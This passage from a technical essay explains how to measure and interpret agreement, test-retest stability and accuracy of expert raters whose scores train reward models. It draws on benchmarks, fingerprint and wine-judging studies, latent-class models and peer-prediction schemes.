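| Experts averaged | Ceiling | Real correlation if 0.6 is shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
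| 3 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Reward models often learn from pairs, so it helps to translate these correlations into choices between two proposals. If scores and quality both follow bell curves, the higher-scored of two random proposals is better 86% of the time at a correlation of 0.91 and 76% of the time at 0.72.

The ceiling is most useful when it is low. If the laboratory had found a reliability of 0.20 for the average, the average's correlation with true quality could have been at most 0.45, and the laboratory could have stopped before paying for 30 projects.

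### Agreement on rubric criteria

Many developers now have experts write a list of criteria for each task instead of giving an overall score, and graders mark whether an answer meets each criterion. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions from Scale AI, works this way. Two experts graded the answers of two language models on 101 tasks, criterion by criterion, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.59.

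This kappa is far above the 0.17 for journal referees, but the tasks are very different. A referee weighs up a whole paper, while a PRBench grader might check whether an answer discusses a particular section of the tax code. The two graders also worked from the same list of criteria, so their kappa can't show whether another lawyer would have chosen the same criteria or given them the same weights in the final score. Akyürek and colleagues partly checked the choice of criteria by asking independent experts whether each one was valid, and they agreed in 93.9% of cases. That figure isn't corrected for chance, and accepting someone else's criterion is easier than coming up with it independently.

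The largest body of evidence on such judgements comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one AI answer with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

To find out where the variation came from, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model with one term for the physician and one for the criterion. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance and the criterion for 15.8%. They interpret the remaining 81.8%, the residual, as physicians reacting differently to particular cases plus occasion noise. But the model has no term for the case, so the residual also includes real differences between answers. For example, if one answer includes advice to call an ambulance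 and another omits it, and every physician marks the first "met" and the second "not met", that difference ends up in the residual even though the physicians agree.

Their other results can be used to roughly separate disagreement between physicians from differences between answers. Two physicians judging the same case disagree about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no judgements, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 61% of it, including the 2.4% for physicians. By this estimate, about 23 of the 81.8 percentage points are differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

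If about 39% of the variance lies between cases, a single physician's judgement is about as reliable as a single score at the laboratory, and the average of five physicians' judgements would have a reliability of about 0.76. The benchmark's labels look noisy mainly because 94.1% of cases had only two graders, whereas Borgohain and Mariathas describe the limit on agreement as largely structural.

Most disagreement was about borderline answers. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases in the group with the lowest pass rates, but on only 1.9% of those that nearly everyone passed. Some of this is true by definition, since the pass rates and the disagreements come from the same judgements. With two graders, for example, a pass rate of 50% means that they disagreed. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded the judgement in question from the pass rate, the pattern remained but explained only about 3%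 of the variation in disagreement.

Their most useful finding concerns missing information. A separate group process among physicians had already labelled many of the conversations by type of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | reference |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

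When context was missing or wording was unclear, the odds of a split among physicians were 2.55 times as high. Real medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. Perhaps when medicine has no clear answer, physicians know this and can still agree on whether a chatbot admitted it.

The missing context itself may not have caused the splits, because criteria about whether an answer asked for more context had the highest disagreement of any group (30.0%) and probably apply more often to conversations that lack context. The type of uncertainty also explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even with the missing facts supplied.

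### What low agreement can mean

A low coefficient doesn't show why the experts differ, and the possible causes need different remedies. The laboratory should check whether its proposals are too alike before looking for a cause in the experts.

If experts disagree because they are careless or tired, their disagreements will follow no pattern, and they won't reproduce their own scores when they see a proposal again. Only repeat ratings can show whether this is the case. Borgohain and Mariathas could not check, because no physician judged the same case twice. Averaging scores reduces this noise, so carelessness or tiredness is the least worrying cause of disagreement.

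Disagreement caused by a vague rubric follows more of a pattern. It is concentrated in particular criteria, and experts give different answers when asked what they took a criterion to mean, like the psychiatrists who disagreed about what counted as a proper disclaimer. The laboratory can ask each expert to define "useful to other researchers" in writing before any discussion. If the definitions differ, it can rewrite the instructions and check whether agreement improves on new proposals. Better wording may not help much, though. In HealthBench, criteria that called for value judgements produced more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording and length of criteria and the length of answers together explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

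Experts may also read the instructions the same way but fill a gap in the proposal differently. One might assume that the team already has access to patient records, while another assumes that it will spend a year getting permission. To test for this, the laboratory can pick 40 practice proposals on which the experts disagreed widely, add the missing details to a randomly chosen 20, and have other experts of the same kind score all 40 again. The unchanged 20 are needed for comparison, because proposals picked for extreme disagreement will usually show less of it the next time even if nothing is changed.

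Sometimes experts understand the question and have the facts but still disagree because they value different things. Such disagreement is stable and often divides the experts into camps. At the laboratory, the scores of two experts correlate at 0.44 on average. If three of the six experts prize bold ideas and three prize sound methods, the average across all 15 pairs could still be 0.44, with average correlations of 0.59 within camps and 0.34 between them. But there are ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three, and the best-looking division will always seem somewhat meaningful, even if it arose by chance. The laboratory should therefore identify the camps using half of the proposals and check whether they reappear in the other half.

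When experts split into two camps, the right response depends on whether the score is meant to predict an outcome or express a standard. If it is a prediction, as at the laboratory, the finished projects can help show which camp is right. If it expresses a standard, both camps may be competent, and it is better to keep two scores, or decide openly whose standard the reward model should learn, than to average them.

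### How a rubric can raise agreement by narrowing the question

Concrete criteria usually improve reliability because they leave raters less room to differ, and Stanford AIMS Lab recommends them for AI judges. But a rubric can improve reliability either by getting raters to interpret the question the same way or by replacing it with an easier one.

Suppose the laboratory drops its overall score and has the experts count how many of ten items a proposal contains, such as a sample size, a control group and a named main outcome. Careful readers would nearly always agree, so the reliability might reach 0.95, which would raise the ceiling to 0.97. But a proposal can contain all ten items and still not be useful. If a perfectly accurate count correlated only 0.50 with usefulness, the actual count would correlate 0.50 × √0.95 = 0.49. That is lower than the 0.53 for one expert's overall score and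 the 0.72 for the average of six experts' scores.

Rubric builders have a reason to favor criteria that experts easily agree on, because they can measure agreement immediately but not validity. PRBench requires each criterion to be true or false, to cover exactly one aspect, and to be objective enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. These rules are sensible for grading, but they can conflict with PRBench's further requirement that the criteria together cover every aspect of a perfect answer. There may be no true-or-false criterion, applied the same way by most readers, for whether an argument is persuasive as a whole or a research idea opens up a new field, so the rubric either omits these qualities or replaces them with something easier to check.

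Training the experts, like rewriting the rubric, can raise agreement without making the ratings more accurate. Stemler reports a warning that training judges until they are forced into consensus can make their ratings less independent and threaten the validity of the scores. For example, if the trainer teaches all six experts to reward a long methods section, they will agree more because they share the same error.

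To check for narrowing, the laboratory can have some experts give overall scores without seeing the rubric, and compare these with the rubric scores for the same proposals. Noise in either set of scores lowers the correlation between them. To correct for this, the laboratory can divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if the ten-item count correlated 0.50 with the average overall score of six experts, the corrected correlation would be 0.50 / √(0.95 × 0.83) = 0.56, which is too low for two measures of the same thing. The laboratory should then read the proposals that the two methods rank most differently, and ask the experts what they saw in them that the rubric left out.

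## Asking the same experts to rate the same work twice

Two experts' scores at the laboratory correlate at only 0.44, partly because of lasting personal preferences and partly because of occasion noise. To separate the two, the laboratory compares each expert's first scores for 30 proposals with their scores for the same proposals four weeks later. An expert's test-retest stability is how closely the two sets of scores match.

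Few people who collect ratings for language models run this test. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 language-processing papers reported test-retest stability. Very few of the practitioners had measured it either, although one called it "low-hanging fruit" for judging an annotator's quality.

### Disguising the repeats

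An expert who remembers giving a proposal a 7 will probably give it a 7 again, even if a fresh reading would have led to a 5. The laboratory therefore shuffles the repeats among new proposals, doesn't announce that any will come back, and hides all earlier scores in the rating software. It keeps the instructions the same, because an expert with a revised rubric would be answering a different question. It also picks the repeats at random. If it repeated only the very good and very bad proposals, the experts would look more consistent than they are.

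In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of fingerprints each that they had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners did not know that they had seen the prints before, and the software did not let them go back to earlier decisions.

When experts compare two texts side by side, researchers can swap their order the second time, so that a habit of favouring whichever comes first isn't mistaken for a stable opinion. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this with pairs of AI responses, and every repeat rating fell within one point of the original. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, because two scores picked at random would meet it 52% of the time. The share of exact matches, or a correlation, is more informative.

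### How long to wait

If the gap between the two ratings is too short, experts remember their first scores. If it is too long, they may have learned something in the meantime, and a change of mind will look like noise.

The gap between the two ratings varies widely across studies. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists on a training course scored 15 tumour samples on one day and again on the next. Across 4,441 pairs of readings, they gave the same verdict 95.9% of the time at one cut-off and 91.4% at another, but some may have remembered the samples overnight. The pathologist in *Early identification of neoadjuvant therapy non-response via multimodal immune-imaging biomarkers* waited eight weeks before rereading biopsy slides. *Leveraging digital pathology to enhance breast cancer diagnosis in low-resource settings* used a two-week gap, but the pathologists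 read glass slides the first time and digital images the second, so any difference between their readings could come from the change of medium.

Ulery and colleagues could compare a short gap with a long one because some prints had appeared twice in the original test, typically a week apart. After a gap of days, examiners repeated 92.2% of their decisions about whether a print was good enough to identify someone. After seven months, they repeated 89.7%. About three quarters of the inconsistency seen at seven months was already there within days. But research proposals are probably easier to remember than fingerprints, because each has a topic and an argument. Four weeks is a compromise, and the laboratory can check it by asking the experts afterwards which proposals they recognised. If an expert's two scores agree much more closely for those proposals than for the rest, memory has probably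 inflated the agreement.

Raters can learn substantially even over a few weeks. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. Agreement between each person's two sets of labels for those 30 texts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts.

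Some of these changes looked like improvements, but they don't show that the later labels were more accurate. The experts listed an average of 3.27 possible consequences per text in the second round, up from 2.28, and annotators often replaced a broad label with a more specific one. A language model given 30 of the texts as examples also matched the annotators' labels on the other texts slightly better when the examples had second-round labels, with an overlap score of 0.536 instead of 0.521. But the annotators had a calibration session after the first round, so the model may have scored higher only because the second-round labels and the test labels followed the same conventions.

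The laboratory can look for learning by checking which way the scores changed. Noise moves scores up and down at random, whereas learning should often move several experts' scores for a proposal in the same direction and bring their scores closer together. If two experts' scores on the repeated proposals correlated at 0.44 in the first session and at 0.65 in the second, practice would be a likely reason. The laboratory could then give experts a longer practice round before collecting the scores it will use.

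### Separating noise from preference

Without leniency, which doesn't affect the ranking, the variance in one expert's scores is 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 3.6. On a second reading, the expert's score again reflects the item part and the expert's personal preference, which together account for 2.8, but the occasion noise is new. A second expert shares only the item part. This gives two correlations:

same expert, two occasions = (1.6 + 1.2) / 3.6 = 0.78

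two experts = 1.6 / 3.6 = 0.44

Occasion noise makes up 22% of the variance (the shortfall from 1 to 0.78), and stable preference makes up a third (the drop from 0.78 to 0.44). An expert's two scores for the same proposal differ by about 1.0 point on average, while two experts' scores differ by about 1.7 points when differences in leniency are included.

The laboratory needs both correlations because experts within very different groups can agree with each other equally well. The table compares the laboratory's experts with an imaginary group who have few lasting preferences but score erratically. Reliability here does not account for how leniently each expert scores.

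| | Laboratory's experts | Erratic experts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of rater-by-item preference | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Variance of occasion noise | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Correlation between two experts | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Retest correlation | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Reliability of one expert reading twice | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Reliability of two experts reading once | 0.62 | 0.62 |

For the erratic group, a second reading by the same expert is nearly as good as a second expert, and shorter sessions might also help. At the laboratory, a second expert is clearly better. Even if one expert reread each proposal until occasion noise averaged out, reliability would reach only 1.6 / 2.8 = 0.57, less than two experts achieve by reading each proposal once.

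A retest can help locate the unclear part of a question, but more readings or more experts won't fix it. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story, choosing from seven functions. When the expert repeated the task months later, they cut the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently in every myth. Both readings went through much the same functions but started them one step apart, so the best way to get steadier labels would be to define more clearly where each function begins.

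This was a single reader with three texts, but the laboratory can use the same approach. It could have experts score the importance of the question and the soundness of the method separately on both occasions. If only the importance scores are inconsistent, the laboratory should rewrite the definition of importance.

A correlation also misses any general shift between sessions. If an expert marks everything half a point lower the second time, the retest correlation is still 0.78, so the laboratory should compare the session averages as well.

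### How well experts repeat their own judgements

Wine judges scored the same wine inconsistently even when little time passed between tastings. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four tasted a flight of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave them scores ranging from bronze to gold.

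Requiring a judge's three scores for the same wine to fall within one medal group is a strict test, since a small change in a score near a boundary is enough to fail it. But a small change can't explain the difference between a bronze and a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, which suggests that a competition could trust them more to reject bad wines than to choose the winners.

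Fingerprint examiners were much more consistent. When Ulery and colleagues retested them, they repeated 89.1% of their correct decisions that two prints came from the same person and 90.6% of those that two prints came from different people. Chance agreement inflates these raw percentages. For the simpler question of whether a print was good enough to identify someone, the published counts give a kappa of 0.78.

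On prints that divided the examiners, the same examiner's two decisions differed 16.7% of the time, and two different examiners' decisions differed 24.8% of the time. Examiners disagreed with themselves about two thirds as often as they disagreed with each other. The equivalent ratio at the laboratory, using squared differences, is 1.6 / 4.8, or one third. Much of the examiners' disagreement came from borderline prints on which individual examiners changed their decisions, whereas the differences between the laboratory's experts are more lasting.

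The examiners' difficulty ratings also helped predict which identifications they would repeat. They repeated 92% of identifications they had rated as medium or easier, but only 69% of those they had rated as difficult. The laboratory could ask its experts to mark difficult proposals and use its extra ratings on those.

The researchers knew which prints really matched, so they could also measure how often examiners repeated their mistakes. They retested 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly decided that two prints came from different people. The same examiner repeated the mistake in 68 of them, or 30%. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have made the same mistake 19% of the time. A second look by the same expert would therefore catch many errors, but a different expert would catch more.

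### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

An expert who gives nearly every proposal a 6 would do well on consistency alone, so the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, also measures how well a judge tells items apart. Weiss and Shanteau proposed it in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, arguing that an expert must treat different cases differently and similar cases alike. For numerical scores, the index is

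CWS = mean square between items / mean square within repeats

The index divides the mean square between items, which measures discrimination, by the mean square within repeats, which measures inconsistency. For one expert at the laboratory who reads each proposal twice, the mean square within repeats is the occasion noise, 0.8. The mean square between items is the occasion noise plus twice the stable variance, or 0.8 + 2 × 2.8 = 6.4. The index is therefore 6.4 / 0.8 = 8.0.

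The index is the F ratio from a standard analysis of variance, and Gwet (2008), in *Intrarater Reliability*, gives formulas that link this ratio to the retest correlation. With n readings per item,

retest correlation = (CWS − 1) / (CWS + n − 1)

For the laboratory's expert, this is (8 − 1) / (8 + 1) = 0.78, the same figure as before. With two readings, an index of 1 corresponds to a correlation of 0, an index of 3 to 0.50 and an index of 19 to 0.90. The index adds little to a retest correlation computed this way. It is also harder to compare across studies because it rises with the number of readings. With three readings per proposal, the same expert would have an index of 11.5 rather than 8.

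The index is also imprecise for individuals. With 30 repeated proposals, an expert whose index is measured at 8 could plausibly have a true value from about 4 to 17, so the laboratory shouldn't rank its six experts by it. Reading fewer proposals many times wouldn't help much. Gwet finds that for a fixed number of ratings and a reliability above 0.5, two to four readings per item give the most precise estimate.

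The index uses no correct answers, so one way to test it is on tasks that have them. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues did this with mental arithmetic and golf in *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009). Twenty students added and multiplied pairs of numbers under time pressure and later repeated the same problems. Twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine starting points. The researchers ranked the participants by true accuracy and checked how well two measures reproduced that ranking: the index, and how close each participant came to the group's average answer, or consensus.

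| Rank correlation with true accuracy | Mental arithmetic | Golf putting |
|---|---|---|
| CWS index | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Closeness to consensus | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The index contained some information about accuracy, but consensus did better in both tasks. With so few participants, the index's true correlation with accuracy could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.75 for arithmetic and from 0.15 to 0.90 for putting. Both tasks also favoured consensus, because the participants were aiming at the same obvious target. If every golfer had misjudged the distance in the same way, the consensus would have been wrong too.

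For golf, the researchers calculated the index from how far the ball rolled, without using the position of the target. A golfer who hit every ball exactly 20 centimetres too far would therefore get the same index as one who hit every ball the right distance.

Evidence that the index identifies experts is mixed. Weiss and Shanteau reported two studies in which it separated experts from non-experts. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk of flying in different weather. The three groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly, and the scores were unrelated to flight experience. Perhaps people don't need flying experience to consistently rate a thunderstorm as more dangerous than a clear sky.

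A judge can also get a high index by consistently using the wrong feature. Suppose one of the laboratory's experts scores proposals almost entirely by length, with a stable variance of 3.5 and occasion noise of only 0.1. This expert's index would be (0.1 + 2 × 3.5) / 0.1 = 71, about nine times that of a colleague who thinks hard about each proposal. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and call a high index necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

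Something similar may happen in wine tasting. A summary from UC Davis describes a study in which 64% of judges discriminated better among red wines than among white ones. The researchers suggest the judges may have used the colour of red wines as a cue to quality. Colour intensity tends to go with flavour, so the cue may be useful for ordinary wines, but a producer could exploit it by making a wine darker without making it better.

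### Passing and failing a retest

A retest also gives an upper limit on the validity of one expert's scores, which is the square root of the retest correlation. If that correlation were 0.30, the limit would be 0.55, and the laboratory could rule out using this expert's single readings to choose between close proposals. It couldn't yet rule out the panel, because the average of six such experts could still have a reliability of 0.72 if they had no lasting preferences of their own. A retest correlation can also be low because the expert learned between ratings, in which case the later scores may be worth keeping.

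At the actual figure of 0.78, the limit is 0.88. This is higher than the ceiling of 0.67 derived from agreement between experts, because that ceiling treated personal preferences as noise. One expert's preferences might track quality better than the others' do, but a retest can't identify that expert, because someone with mistaken preferences could be just as consistent.

A high retest correlation is also not evidence against shared error, because shared error affects an expert's score the same way both times. Very high stability can even be a sign that the labels came from a language model. In the study by Shvets, language models started each function in the same place every time, while the human reader did not, and Shvets proposes using this difference to detect model labels presented as human. Because the study had only one human reader, its result is a reason to ask an unusually steady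 expert how they worked, but not to accuse them.

Stable errors are more dangerous for a reward model than random ones. If an expert scores some proposals too high and others too low at random, much of the noise will cancel out over enough training examples. But if the expert always adds a point for a long methods section, the reward model will learn to do the same, and more examples from that expert won't correct it.

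## Estimating rater accuracy from the ratings alone

Some statistical models estimate how often each expert is right, unlike a retest, which shows whether an expert gives consistent ratings, or kappa, which shows whether experts agree. The models treat the right answers as unknown and infer both those answers and each expert's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. Accurate experts agree because they are all close to the truth, while someone who guesses agrees with the others only by chance.

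### Three raters who agree 68% of the time

Suppose three of the laboratory's experts also say, yes or no, whether each proposal's results would be useful. The right answer is yes for half of the proposals, each expert is as good at recognising useful proposals as useless ones, and each pair of experts agrees on 68% of the proposals.

Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, then

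p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, so (2p − 1)² = 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36

This makes 2p − 1 equal to 0.6, so each expert is 80% accurate. An accuracy of 20% also solves the equation, because experts who are usually wrong agree just as often. The user has to rule that out by assumption. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for the statistics program Stan, suggests starting assumptions that favour better-than-chance accuracy.

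Three raters are enough to estimate each rater's accuracy, even if their accuracies differ. If p is a rater's accuracy, then for any pair, 2 × (agreement rate) − 1 equals the product of the two raters' values of 2p − 1. If A and B agree on 74% of proposals, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A's value of 2p − 1 is then √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so A's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. Two raters are not enough because they give only one equation for two unknowns.

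The sums would be different if useful proposals were rare, because experts who usually said no would often agree by chance.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

The standard method for the general case comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to combine patient histories taken by several doctors. It gives every rater an error table, which lists how often that rater gives each answer when the right answer is yes and when it is no. The algorithm then works as follows:

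1. Take the majority's answer to each item as the right one.
2. Using those answers, calculate each rater's error table and the share of items whose right answer is yes.
3. For each item, multiply the share of yes items by the probability that each rater would answer as they did if yes were right. Do the same for no. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
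4. Go back to step 2, using these probabilities in place of the majority's answers, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

In the laboratory's example, all three experts agree on 52% of proposals and split two to one on the other 48%. Each expert sides with the majority 84% of the time, so the first estimate of accuracy is 84%. This is too high, because each expert's own vote helped make the majority. Step 3 corrects for this by treating a two-to-one verdict as only 84% certain. The next estimates are 81.1%, 80.3% and 80.1%, and they settle at 80%. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", reliably finds only the best fit to the ratings under the model's assumptions.

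The category the model finds most probable can differ from the majority's choice. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, where 20% of items belong to category 1 and the rest to category 2. Two raters choose category 1 for an item and a third chooses category 2. But the first two wrongly put 40% and 30% of category 2 items in category 1, while the third wrongly puts only 10% of category 1 items in category 2. The products in step 3 are 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.0768 for category 2, so the probability of category 1 is only 11%.

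A rater who says yes to 90% of items regardless of their content does not affect the result, because their answer multiplies both products by the same number. A very strict expert can still be informative, since a yes from them is strong evidence that the true answer is yes.

For scores from 1 to 10, each error table would have 90 free probabilities, but the laboratory has only 120 first scores from each expert to estimate them. *AGORA* (2026), which describes a method for combining the scores of AI judges, also points out that if quality is continuous, sorting items into separate classes leaves an error that more items won't remove.

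### Consensus analysis and the V-Dem models

Consensus analysis needs less data because it describes each rater by a single number for competence. It assumes that raters are as good at recognising a yes as a no, and it gives more weight to more competent raters. Weller and Mann (1997), in *Assessing Rater Performance without a "Gold Standard" Using Consensus Theory*, applied it to readings of elbow X-rays and compared the results with follow-up findings. They also ran it on 1,200 simulated data sets, some of which included raters who leaned towards one answer. When competence was high, the estimates of competence and the diagnoses were accurate even with such raters. A laboratory without follow-up data wouldn't know whether its experts were competent enough.

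Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which experts rate countries' political institutions, needs a model for ordered scores. *IRT models for expert-coded panel data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2017) compares six models on 1,048 experts' ratings of freedom from political killings. The models assume that each expert perceives a country's true position on a continuous scale with some error, then converts that perception into a score from 1 to 5. In the fullest versions, each expert has their own reliability and their own cut-offs between scores, so one expert can call killings "occasional" and another can call them "frequent" without either being wrong. This approach suits the laboratory's 10-point scores better than an error table does.

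One expert on Russia rated the Stalin years as the freest from political killings. The models that estimate reliability gave this expert's ratings little weight, which seems right. But they also give little weight to anyone whose ratings depart from their colleagues' pattern, because they assume that the average expert is unbiased after adjustment for the cut-offs.

Marquardt and Pemstein also simulated ratings and found that the models beat simple averages when experts differed in reliability and cut-offs, and did about as well when they didn't. But they used the real experts' average ratings as the "true" values, so the simulation could not test what happens when experts make the same mistakes.

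### The same 68% from a shared cue

Now suppose the three experts respond to polished writing instead of usefulness. Half the proposals are polished, and judging by polish gives the right answer for only 60% of all proposals. Each expert independently follows polish 80% of the time and goes against it the other 20%. Two experts agree when both follow it or both go against it, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Each is right only 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time.

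| | Experts judge usefulness | Experts follow polish |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of each pair | 68% | 68% |
| Proposals on which all three agree | 52% | 52% |
| Accuracy estimated by the model | 80% | 80% |
| Real accuracy of one expert | 80% | 56% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 98% | 60% |
| Majority answers that are right, with unlimited experts | 100% | 60% |

Every pattern of answers is equally common in both cases, so the model can't distinguish them. It correctly estimates how closely the experts follow polish, but reports this shared error as accuracy.

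The estimates assume conditional independence, which means that once we know the right answer to an item, one rater being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong too. This assumption fails when the experts' ratings follow polish. Two experts are then both wrong on 28% of proposals, compared with 19% if their errors were independent. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), which derives the formulas for three medical tests, concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when this assumption fails.

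With three raters, checking how well the model fits won't help detect dependent answers. Their yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, which gives seven independent proportions, and the model has seven unknowns: the share of yes items and two error rates per rater. It can therefore fit dependent answers perfectly. Some kinds of dependence become visible with more raters, but *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues) found problems with relying on tests of fit to detect it.

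*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) more cautiously considers every set of accuracies that the answers logically allow, including those with correlated errors. With this approach, the three experts' average accuracy could be anywhere from 16%, if the majority is always wrong, to 84%, if it is always right.

Correlated errors are common among AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority of 100 human annotators as the right answer. On the main data set, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

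k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation of errors)

Nine judges were therefore worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's algorithm did worse than a simple majority vote on this data set (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another (89.5% against 88.7%). Human experts may be less alike than language models, but Kohli could measure the correlation between the judges' errors only because there was an answer key, and any mistake that most of the 100 annotators shared would have gone into that key.

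### Partial remedies

The laboratory can recruit experts from different schools of thought, who are less likely to share a cue. Suppose one school follows polish and another follows fashionable methods, each cue is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Experts would still agree 68% of the time within a school, but only 51% of the time between schools. That gap would be a clear warning that experts within a school share a cue, though it wouldn't show which school was right, if either. If both schools followed polish, there would be no gap to detect.

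Raters with different backgrounds may still make similar errors. In Kohli's panel of models, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer than between models from different developers, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from two developers.

Having raters use separate methods may work better. One group could read the full proposals while another reads plain-language summaries written to a fixed template, so that polish could influence only the first group. The summaries might omit something important, so low agreement between the groups would need investigating before it was attributed to polish.

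Statisticians have also built models that allow for correlated errors, but *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) notes that researchers often don't know whether the errors are correlated. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, urge caution about these models too. If the laboratory knows how much of the agreement comes from polish, it can use the model to subtract that amount, but it can't learn the amount from the ratings.

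Treating the most senior expert's ratings as correct biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Walter and Irwig make this point about senior clinicians, whose judgments are tempting to use this way.

### Asking experts to predict one another's answers

Other methods also ask raters to predict what the others will say. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed giving an answer a high score if it is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts call a proposal useless when the group predicted 15%, that answer scores log(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, while "useful" scores log(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. Raters also earn points for accurate predictions. Under the method's assumptions, raters maximise their expected score by answering truthfully, even when they think they are in the minority.

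*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested this by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items were invented. In the experiments, the scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

An honest expert can still be wrong. In *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021) designed a related scheme that rewards reviewers when their scores help to predict a colleague's. This encourages effort and honesty, provided the other reviewers are honest too, but it doesn't address whether reviewers' shared opinions reflect a paper's importance. If every reviewer favors polished papers, an honest report of how polished a paper seems will predict colleagues' scores very well.

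The "surprisingly popular" rule uses the same kind of prediction to look for the right answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, and the rule selects it.

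Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. In other questions, dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions and art professionals judged the prices of artworks. The art professionals were reluctant to call any work expensive. For a $100,000 piece, the average professional correctly priced it above $30,000 about 30% of the time, and the majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when about a quarter of the professionals voted for it.

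The gains were smaller for events that hadn't happened yet, which are closer to the laboratory's problem. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the rule with majority voting and with FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting website. These are the results for participants who did well on a test of relevant knowledge, or, for basketball, came from a knowledgeable group:

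| Correct predictions | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 election races | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The rule made only 2.5 to 6.5 more correct predictions per study than the majority did, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, it did worse than the majority (71.8% against 77.3%). An earlier study, *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, reports that the rule beat every alternative tested, but Rutchick and colleagues describe the same study as finding that majority voting did better.

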